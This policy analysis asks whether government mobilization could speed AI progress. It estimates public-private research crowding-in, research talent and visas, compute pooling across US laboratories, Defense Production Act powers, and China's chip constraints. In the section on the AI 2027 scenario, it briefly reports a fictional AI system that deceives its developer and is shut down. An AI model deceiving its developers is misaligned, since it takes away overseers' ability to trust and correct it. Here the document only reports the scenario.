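A simple comparison of public and private spending could not show the effect of public money, because governments choose which industries to fund. Public money will look harmful if governments use it to rescue industries that are cutting research, and more effective than it is if they back industries that are already growing. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defense budgets, which happen in response to wars, elections and terrorist attacks rather than an industry's prospects. For example, US spending on defense research rose from 0.45% of GDP in 2001 to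 0.59% in 2008, after the September 11 attacks.

To predict public research funding in each industry, they multiplied each country's total defense research spending in a given year by the industry's expected share, based on US and French patterns. Aerospace always gets a large share and textiles a small one, so a bigger defense budget should raise public research funding much more in aerospace. They then used this prediction as an instrumental variable, measuring how private research responded to the part of public funding it explained.

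Moretti and colleagues studied 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. In their preferred estimate, private research rises by 0.518% for each 1% rise in public funding, though the 95% range is wide, from roughly 0.12% to 0.92%. They also followed about 12,500 French firms and found a smaller effect within individual firms, where private research rose by about 0.12% for each 1% rise in subsidies.

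An attack might also lead aircraft makers to do more research because they expect more orders, whether or not the government funds any of it. Moretti and colleagues tested whether military spending on wages and on purchases unrelated to research also predicted private research. It did not, although the economists say they can't completely rule out an effect of expected demand.

Moretti and colleagues have good causal evidence that companies spent more of their own money, but weaker evidence that companies employed more researchers. In simple correlations, the number of research workers rose by more than their pay, as it would if researchers moved in from other industries or countries. But the defense-budget method gave international estimates for jobs and wages that were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

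### Why the results differ

The disagreement is much older than these two papers. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results from the previous 35 years, and 11 of them showed public research money replacing private money overall. Studies of firms or smaller units found replacement more often (9 of 19) than studies of industries or whole economies (2 of 14).

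The wage effect in David and Hall's model is part of the reason. A grant to one firm hardly changes national pay, but a large national program raises it, which makes private spending look larger. New technical opportunities can also make public money seem to increase private spending, because they attract both to the same industries at once. David and colleagues therefore did not treat their count as conclusive, and they doubted that there was a single right answer. More recent studies have more often found that public money draws in private spending.

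Researchers can also move between industries. If the government funds aerospace, aerospace companies can hire engineers away from carmakers, and both public and private research in aerospace will grow. Goolsbee looked at the national total, which grows only if people enter research or arrive from abroad. Moretti and colleagues' conclusion about industries and Goolsbee's about the country could therefore both be right over the same few years.

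Between 1998 and 2003 Congress nearly doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that this was a 76% increase after consumer price inflation, or 66% after inflation in the cost of biomedical research. Research costs therefore rose only about 6% more than consumer prices, far less than would be expected if the supply of researchers were fixed.

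Immigration helps explain this. The number of postdoctoral researchers, who do most of the hands-on work in laboratories, grew by 18%. Many of the additional postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of the foreign-born had trained outside the United States. The number of people leading laboratories barely changed.

The extra people did not clearly produce more science. US biomedical publications kept growing at about their earlier pace, although the papers may have been better. Freeman and Van Reenen think the speed of the increase wasted some of the money, because setting up five new laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. When growth stopped, people who had joined during the boom competed for fewer grants. The success rate for first-time applicants fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006.

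Public research funding is likely to achieve more over longer periods, because higher pay has time to attract students and discoveries have time to spread. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found that increases in US nondefense research budgets eventually raised innovation and business productivity. But the forecasts of state mobilization concern the next few years.

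### Why the crowding-in estimate does not carry over to AI

The figure of 0.518 is a ratio of percentages. To turn it into dollars, one has to multiply by the amount of private spending for each public dollar:

extra private dollars per extra public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

| Case | Private spending per public dollar | Extra private spending per extra public dollar |
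|---|---|---|
| Average in the international data of Moretti and colleagues | about $12 | about $6 |
| US aerospace in 2002 | $1.24 | $0.64 |
| AI, with illustrative figures | $50 | about $26 |

The AI row is based on assumed public spending of $10 billion and private spending of $500 billion. A 10% increase in public spending would add $1 billion. If private spending then rose by 5% to 6%, that $1 billion would have led to another $25 billion to $30 billion in private spending. Even the low end of the statistical range would imply an increase of nearly $6 billion.

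The problem is more obvious in a full mobilization. If public spending rose 25-fold, to $250 billion, the same elasticity would multiply private spending by 5.3, adding more than $2 trillion a year. Chip factories are nearly sold out, so nobody could spend that much at close to today's prices. Moretti and colleagues measured responses to ordinary changes in research budgets, in industries where public money was a much larger part of the total, so their estimate can't be used to predict the effect of a change this large.

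The reasons they give for crowding in are also weaker in AI. One is that public money pays for laboratories and equipment that companies can reuse for their own projects, but AI companies have already built their data centers. The second is that companies sometimes can't borrow enough for risky research, but the largest AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The third is that discoveries spread to other firms, which would happen much less in a secret government project.

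Private AI spending also differs from the spending Moretti and colleagues counted, which was research and development. Much of the $500 billion would pay for chips that serve customers. Crowding in is more likely for university groups and small companies, where a grant of computing time can let them start a project that would otherwise be impossible.

Goolsbee's wage effect also applies only partly to AI, because he studied research in which salaries made up most of the cost. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, so doubling everyone's pay would raise the company's combined spending on compute and labor by only a seventh. A government competing for resources would hurt AI companies more by raising chip prices than by raising researchers' pay.

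### Could a government hire the leading AI researchers?

In 2025 Meta offered one researcher about $250 million over four years. That was exceptional, but OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops at about $197,000 a year in 2026. The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, offered roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

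A determined government could get around federal pay rules. Contractors run most of the national laboratories and set their own salaries, and the multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed would leave researchers on company payrolls. The cost would not be prohibitive either. In May 2025, Reuters reported industry estimates that between a few dozen and about a thousand researchers are behind the main advances in language models. Paying 1,000 people $10 million each would cost $10 billion a year, about 4% of the $244 billion in Berg and Ho's project.

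But almost all of these people already work on advanced AI. If the government hires 300 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the country has the same 1,000 researchers as before, and the companies will probably raise pay to keep the other 700. The government might use the 300 better by coordinating their work, for example by stopping them from solving the same problem in three separate companies.

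The wider pool is easier to expand because physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can learn to do useful AI research in much less time than a doctorate takes. Companies already recruit them, and with pay this high, most of those who would switch fields for money probably have an offer or will soon get one. So public money would mostly add people whom companies had passed over, perhaps because of legal barriers or because they were too early in their careers.

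### What only a state can change

David and Hall observe that, apart from wartime mobilization, immigration is the main way to get more trained researchers quickly. Doctorate figures from American universities support this. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 a year, while the number of noncitizens roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 9,000. Noncitizens therefore made up more than two thirds of the growth. Romer concludes that foreign students responded to new university places much more strongly than Americans did.

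The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, has an annual limit of 85,000 new places for companies, and the government usually holds a lottery because demand is higher. Permanent residence can take much longer, and Indian applicants can wait for decades, because citizens of any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the places each year. Congress could exempt AI researchers from both limits at almost no cost.

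An exemption from the visa lottery would help the most famous researchers least. Many of them qualify for the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no annual limit, so private employers can already hire them. The exemption would do more for recent graduates who lose the lottery and go home. It would also add more to American AI than to AI as a whole, because a researcher who moves from London to San Francisco does not change the world's total research capacity unless the move brings much better access to compute or colleagues.

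A secret project could easily reduce the number of people who can work on AI, because its researchers would need security clearances. Clearances normally require US citizenship, and Freeman and Van Reenen note that the National Security Agency and various defense laboratories hire only citizens for critical research. Yet the research group MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Many of those from China are not US citizens. Even for citizens, a top secret clearance took around eight months on average in 2025.

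To keep these people, a government would have to process clearances faster, make exceptions for noncitizens, or restrict secrecy to a small part of the work. Companies cannot do any of this for a classified project. But these changes would mostly prevent a loss that the project had caused, and researchers who disliked the new rules might leave anyway.

The government could also move some of its own scientists and engineers to AI. The Energy Department counted about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff who could take part in the Genesis Mission, a program it began in November 2025 to use AI and its supercomputers for scientific research. Few of them have trained a large language model, and work on nuclear weapons or fusion would suffer if many left it. But moving them would add people to AI without taking any from AI companies, and many already hold security clearances.

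Romer mainly complained that the government kept subsidizing demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. The number of undergraduate computer science degrees showed no strong upward trend across the 1980s and 1990s, even as personal computers and the internet spread. Students heard little about salaries, and science departments could keep classes small by grading hard. Romer proposed paying universities to award more science and engineering degrees and giving graduate students fellowships.

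Such programs would probably add people, but late. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2031 at the earliest. Shorter courses respond faster. The number of master's degrees in engineering rose by about 70% between 1981 and 1995, while the number of undergraduate engineering degrees showed no net change. A one-year course for physicists and programmers, with enough compute to run real experiments, could produce graduates before the end of 2028. Its value would depend on whether those graduates could do work that AI systems couldn't already do.

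### How much would extra researchers speed up AI?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and once all the chips are in use, an additional researcher mostly lengthens the wait for them. In 2025 the AI Futures Project modeled an extreme case in which AI systems enlarged the pool of research talent a thousandfold, each new worker was as productive as the best human AI researchers, and compute stayed the same. Progress in the model became only 25 times as fast because the researchers could not run enough experiments.

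The model covers a thousandfold increase in researchers, and a government could at best manage a small fraction of that. A rough way to scale the result down is to assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings and gives a 25-fold speedup in the model, so the speed of progress would be proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.47 (ln 25 / ln 1,000).

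| Size of the research pool | Speed of progress | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% larger | 1.05 times | about 2 weeks |
| 25% larger | 1.11 times | 1.3 months |
| Twice as large | 1.38 times | 4.6 months |
| Four times as large | 1.91 times | 11 months |

The scaling could understate or overstate what extra researchers would contribute. Limited compute should reduce the gains from a 10% increase in researchers less than those from a thousandfold increase, so the first few extra researchers may contribute more than the table suggests. But the model assumes that every researcher is as good as the best alive, and a government would mostly be adding less experienced people.

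The AI Futures Project used its result to argue that if China eventually had two to four times as much talent as the United States, the advantage would barely matter. That seems to go too far, since in the table four times as many equally good researchers would nearly double the speed of progress. The argument is much stronger when applied to a public program of realistic size. Adding 100 equally good researchers to a pool of 1,000 would gain about two weeks of progress in the first year.

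By late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Extra people therefore add less to any work that AI can also do. If AI does half of the research, hiring 10% more people raises total research work by only 5%. By the same scaling, the gain after a year falls from two weeks to about eight days, or to about three days if AI does 80% of the research.

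The calculation assumes that people and AI systems can replace each other. AI systems can't yet replace people in some tasks, such as choosing which problem is worth a month of computing time or noticing that a promising result is an error. If AI agents can run a hundred experiments overnight but need a good researcher to interpret the results, that researcher becomes more valuable. A government would then gain more from bringing in 50 people with excellent judgment than from training 5,000 programmers, but companies already compete hardest for those 50 people.

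A laboratory that wants more research done can increasingly give its AI agents more compute instead of hiring people. It can do this as soon as the chips are running, without waiting for anyone to get a visa or finish a doctorate. But the agents need chips that their experiments also need, so as AI does more of the research, a shortage of researchers increasingly becomes a shortage of compute.

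## What could a government gain by combining compute that already exists?

A government that can't get many more chips can still change who uses the ones already running. Pooling several owners' chips under one project doesn't increase the world's total, but it can give that project much more compute than any one developer would have had alone, because each developer has only a modest share. The gain depends on how small the leading developer's share was before pooling and how much of the rest the government could take.

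### Who uses the world's AI compute?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many chips were running by then. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents made up 11% of the total if 16 million were running, and 14% if 12 million were.

OpenAI's total is the most certain of any developer's, although it could be up to 30% lower if the power capacity the company disclosed includes cooling. Anthropic's total is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Google and Meta own most of their chips, and Epoch AI's first guess is that each company's AI laboratory gets about half.

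The table assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 1.9 million | 12% | Slightly under half of Google's chips |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | Disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6% | OpenAI's memo, cloud bills and one large campus |
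| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 0.9 million | 6% | Half of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% | Known data centers |
| Total | about 6.2 million | 38% | |

The total is rough, and Epoch AI itself concludes only that the five together probably had less than half of the world's compute.

Much of the rest serves cloud customers. Google expects just over half of its AI compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, which also serves companies that pay to use its Gemini models. Google and Meta also run large recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Other chips belong to smaller developers or run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some are used to generate images and video, or for work in biology and robotics.

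Cloud companies may use up to another 5% of the world's compute to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. OpenAI receives some of the revenue from its models but doesn't control those chips, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total.

### How much time would pooling gain?

Suppose OpenAI is the leading project and the government adds other developers' compute to it. The table uses the same 16 million H100-equivalents, the formula that converts a multiple of compute into months of growth, and Epoch AI's estimate that the US has 72% of world compute.

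| What the government pools | H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Months gained at 3× yearly growth | Months gained at 4× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.7 million | 1.6 | 5 | 4 |
| The five best-supplied developers | 6.2 million | 3.6 | 14 | 11 |
| Half of the world's compute, all from the US | 8 million | 4.7 | 17 | 13 |
| All US compute | 11.5 million | 6.8 | 21 | 17 |

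The fourfold column is the better guide because OpenAI's compute has been growing at about that rate. The result for half of the world's compute agrees with Berg and Ho's 2025 estimate that consolidation would gain about a year.

If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, the gain at fourfold growth falls to 10 months for the five developers and 11 months for half of the world's compute. If DeepMind was slightly ahead of OpenAI, every multiple in the table is about a tenth too high. No plausible correction would raise the gain from merging two laboratories to a year, because merging can at most double the larger one's compute, which gains six months at fourfold growth.

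These gains are much larger than the few weeks that a year of government chip purchases would add to the world's stock, but the two figures measure different things, because pooling moves one project forward by taking the other laboratories' chips.

Pooled compute is also less useful when it is spread across different types of chip. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Indiana campus had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. DeepMind relies on Google's TPUs, while OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips. A training run normally uses one type of chip, so a merged laboratory would find it easier to run many experiments side by side than to train one enormous model on all its chips. Its research may also gain less than in proportion to the added compute, because some research steps have to be done one after another.

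### Who would lose the compute?

The government could pool the five laboratories' compute without switching off their chatbots. If the other four used about half of their compute to serve users, as OpenAI did, the five together had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for research, 3.6 times OpenAI's 850,000. The project would therefore get the same 11-month gain in research compute. But the other four laboratories would have to stop their own research or continue it under the project's direction.

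Taking compute from outside the five laboratories would gain the government less than combining the laboratories' own compute, at a greater economic cost. Going from the five laboratories to all US compute would add about six months, but the government would have to take more than 5 million H100-equivalents from cloud customers, smaller developers and recommender systems. Meta attributes much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook, and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos, to AI recommendations. Epoch AI thinks the growth of Meta's recommender systems over the past few years could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to the company.

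Customers' payments also help pay for the next chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Its compute spending was reportedly about to double to $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. If the government switched the chips that serve Anthropic's customers to training, it would have to replace most of this revenue or accept that the company would buy less compute the following year.

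Paying the owners a fair price would be expensive too. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. Rental prices have risen since, but even at that rate, renting the other four laboratories' 4.5 million H100-equivalents would cost the government about $80 billion a year, nearly a third of an Apollo-sized budget, without adding any chips.

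### Why does waiting make the gain smaller?

A government can pool the same chips only once, and afterwards the project grows only as fast as new chips arrive. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's stock only because the company's share has been rising. A project that already had most US compute would have little room to increase its share, so its growth would slow to roughly that of the total.

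If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, OpenAI's share will rise by a third each year. The table shows what a government would then gain by giving OpenAI half of the world's compute at different dates.

| Date of pooling | OpenAI's share beforehand | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Months gained at 4× yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 11% | 4.7 | 13 |
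| End of 2026 | 14% | 3.5 | 11 |
| End of 2027 | 19% | 2.6 | 8 |
| End of 2028 | 25% | 2.0 | 6 |

Each year a government waits to pool compute would shorten the lead it gains by about two and a half months. Even if it pooled early, its lead would shrink over time. A project that took half of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would start 13 months ahead of where OpenAI would have been alone, but three years later it would be only six months ahead.

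In a similar illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grows a third faster than the total, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Neither company can count on this, because cloud customers have long contracts for much of the compute. The two companies would also eventually need the whole industry to build faster.

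Private companies are already pooling compute by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held more than half of the compute in xAI's two Memphis data centers, and Anthropic had about 1 million H100-equivalents. Adding Colossus 1 to that would increase Anthropic's compute by about 30%, as much as it would grow in a little over two months if it quadrupled every year.

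The deal combined chips from two of the five best-supplied developers without a merger or a government order. Those chips belong in the private baseline, so a later government project could not count them as its own contribution to Anthropic's compute. But the market is concentrating around a few companies, and as long as OpenAI and Anthropic remain separate, a government could still gain up to six months by merging them.

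### How does *AI 2027* use pooling?

Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* has two endings, and pooling compute is central to the one in which the leading American company slows down. The fictional company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best AI system has been deceiving it. It shuts the system down and trains a safer but less capable one, losing most of its lead over a Chinese competitor, DeepCent.

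In the scenario AI 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American AI companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. This 2.5-fold increase equals ten months of growth if compute triples each year, or eight months if it quadruples. DeepCent, which already has almost all of China's compute, has about 10% of the world's, so OpenBrain goes from having twice as much compute as DeepCent to having five times as much.

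The starting share of 20% looks realistic. If OpenAI had 11% to 14% at the end of 2025 and its share grew by a third each year, it would have 18% to 25% by November 2027. The scenario's 20% also includes compute from a large cloud partner. The scenario puts the United States' share at 70%, close to Epoch AI's 72%. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that OpenBrain can't easily use the other 20%, because the chips are scattered among small clusters, serve critical purposes or would be too hard to secure.

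The 50% share after pooling is harder to reach. OpenBrain has to get 30% of the world's compute from its competitors, but the four laboratories other than OpenAI together had only about 28% at the end of 2025. Selling "most" of that would leave OpenBrain well short of 50%. The laboratories' share may grow by 2027, as Epoch AI expects Anthropic's to. If it doesn't grow enough, the president would also have to take chips that Google and Meta use for cloud customers and recommendations. Those companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, which would be enough, but many more businesses would lose service.

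Even with five times DeepCent's compute, OpenBrain is moving only a third faster by February 2028 in the scenario. Its AI speeds up research 200-fold, and DeepCent's does so 150-fold. These numbers are assumed, and OpenBrain had given up some capability for safety. Still, the forecasters expected pooling compute this way to produce a slow gain over a competitor rather than an immediate jump.

The scenario also depends on the companies' consent. Their leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments for their compute. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. If they refused, the president would need the legal power to override them, and a forced takeover could disrupt the work it was meant to speed up.

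### Could the Defense Production Act be used this way?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in use. Title I covers the government's priority orders, which companies must accept. Title III lets the government fund new production through loans, purchases and purchase commitments. Title VII contains definitions and gives the government several other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with private companies.

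Title III has too little money to buy compute on the scale of a national project. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the act since fiscal year 2020, equal to about five days of the nine largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. A government that wanted to pool compute would therefore rely mainly on Title I.

Before using Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Scarcity would be easy to show because AI chips are nearly sold out. A court challenge would more likely focus on whether national defense requires one AI project to have most of the country's compute.

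The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government take chips from their owners. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. That is a problem for a contingency plan earlier in AI 2027, in which the government would take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. The sale in the later ending fits current law better, mainly because the owners agree to it.

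Ordering computing time would probably be easier for the government than taking over data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the government could place priority orders with Amazon, Microsoft or Google and make the laboratories wait. It would pay for the computing time, and the owners would keep their data centers. The government would still need at least one laboratory to run the project, because these orders would not give it the laboratories' researchers or models.

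Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a literal reading of the act appears to let the president compel contracts and control the distribution of computing resources until no one outside the government project has enough for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

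Presidents have long used the act broadly. Grabow, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have turned it into a general tool of economic intervention by expanding the definition of national defense. Grabow opposes this trend, but it makes an attempt to use the act for AI more likely.

The precedents for moving one company's equipment to a competitor are much weaker. The uses of the Defense Production Act since 2020 that the Congressional Research Service describes are mainly priority contracts, such as those for vaccines, and financial support for industries such as munitions and minerals. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

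The closest AI case came in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic accept unrestricted military use of its Claude models, as ExoBrain (2026) reported. That dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model, so it did not settle whether a president could reassign the chips that run it.

Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. President Trump signed a stopgap spending law in early September that funds the government until that date, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the act from September 30 to the same day.

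Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act, as it has at least 53 times, but the act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably place new orders under existing ones. A project that depended on the act for several years would risk a lapse each time the act came up for renewal.

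Congress may also narrow the president's powers. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the limit might barely delay a determined president.

In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill that would be a more serious obstacle. It would limit control over a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. A government could finish a 100-day training run in that time, but it could not keep companies' chips for a project lasting several years.

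Voluntary agreements are the most secure legal route. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists them among the few parts of the act that do not expire with the rest, and participating companies get a defense against antitrust suits. With the government's approval, the laboratories could use such an agreement to share compute, but any of them could refuse to join.

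## Does the answer differ where private capital is scarcer?

American laboratories already have so much compute that merging several of them would gain only about a year. In countries where companies have less money, a government might be able to add more. China is the main test because it has capable AI companies and a government used to directing investment, but much less private investment in AI than the United States.

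### How much do Chinese companies and the state spend?

Alibaba spent 145 billion yuan on capex from January to September 2026 and Tencent spent 166 billion, or about $46 billion together. These totals are sums of the quarterly figures in KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*, GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) and Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). If both companies spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, they will spend about $66 billion for the year. ByteDance, which founded TikTok, plans to spend up to $70 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Moody's cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. At its second-quarter rate, Baidu would spend about $7 billion a year.

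The four companies are therefore on course to spend roughly $140 billion, about a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend. ByteDance's half of the total is the least certain part because it rests on a press report of an upper limit. Tencent is also paying for chips before it receives them. NextFin News reports that about 51 billion of the 59 billion yuan Tencent spent on capex in the second quarter was prepayment for compute.

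State funding is much harder to measure. The industry ministry runs a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. It had backed a first batch of projects by October, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). A $138 billion venture fund covers AI as well as robotics, quantum technology and other fields. The government expects to raise that money over 20 years, partly from private investors, so it comes to about $7 billion a year across all these fields.

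The highest estimate is that the government supplied $56 billion of China's $98 billion in AI capex in 2025. Its source, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, is weak, and the figure seems to come from a bank's mid-2025 forecast rather than a count of money spent. If it is right and the state spends the same amount in 2026 on top of the four companies' $140 billion, the state's share falls from 57% to under 30%. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) forecasts total Chinese AI investment in 2026 at about what those four companies alone would spend, which implies almost no additional state money. A reasonable range for the state's direct contribution is $10 billion to $60 billion a year.

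China's start-ups depend on the state more than its large companies do. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state capital made up 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, after private investors retreated. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. A joint report by two US House committees, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), finds that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

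Some of that support is probably additional because, unlike Tencent, a start-up that loses money has no profits to borrow against. But start-up fundraising had grown by 185% in a year, so private investors might have returned and funded companies that the state now backs.

The Caixin Global commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that the Chinese state should do far more. Investors in China's stock market are less enthusiastic about AI than those in America's, so in this view state funds and bank credit must pay for computing centers, and some waste is acceptable. The argument assumes that more money would buy more compute.

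### Why can't China simply buy more chips?

Even the largest Chinese companies have limited money. Alibaba's operations and investments used 34 billion yuan more than they brought in during the third quarter, and the company doesn't expect to generate cash again until the second half of 2028 (Rao, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). It raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars by selling shares in August.

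But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that capital spending might fall because of a change in governments' rules on compute, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Tencent had blamed US export restrictions for its low spending in 2025, KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* reported. Another 100 billion yuan from a government would not make it easier for either company to get chips.

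Electricity is a smaller problem in China than in the United States. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides in each industry that AI depends on and found that China leads in energy, while the United States and its allies dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. The Chinese investment bank CICC reached a similar view, reported in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

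The United States has barred China from buying the best AI chips since 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could legally rent them in other countries. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives an estimate of 1 million H100-equivalents from such rentals in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected remote access to make up about a third of China's AI compute by then. The two figures imply that China would have access to about 8.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, only about five times what OpenAI was using two years earlier.

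A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes most of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centers that link their computers must count them together. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters or a parent company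 in the United States.

Chinese companies expect the rule to slow training more than everyday use. According to Ganglani, Tencent can serve its cloud customers with domestic chips, but its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Dolphin Research (2026) estimated in *老黄下课余震* that strict enforcement would deprive Alibaba of about 1.5 gigawatts of American chips in 2027, nearly a fifth of its planned total. Alibaba would then add about 0.55 gigawatts that year instead of 2.

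Smuggling offsets only part of the shortfall. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a sign of smuggled chips. At about $45,000 each, $3 billion would buy fewer than 70,000 H100s.

The Chinese government also restricts supply itself. Early in 2026 the United States opened a way for Chinese companies to buy the H200, a somewhat better chip than the H100, but Dolphin Research thinks they bought very few because Chinese regulators discouraged it. Beijing was giving up compute in the short run to build a market for domestic chips. Nvidia has since stopped those shipments.

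### Can the state get more chips made in China?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's main near-term bottleneck is its capacity to make advanced chips. He said Chinese fabs have to work without ASML's best machines, which print the finest circuits in one pass. They use older machines and print the same layer several times, so more chips come out faulty and each good one costs more. Domestic chips nevertheless made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

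Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000. Huawei rates its chip at about half the H100's 8-bit speed. If Cambricon's chips are equally fast, the two companies' output comes to about 625,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what customers worldwide are buying this year.

China's government is trying hard to raise that number. Chan calls the effort a "Manhattan Project-like program" for semiconductors, in which the state supports companies that make chipmaking machines and Huawei coordinates factories and suppliers. The factories aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, though commercial use is probably years away.

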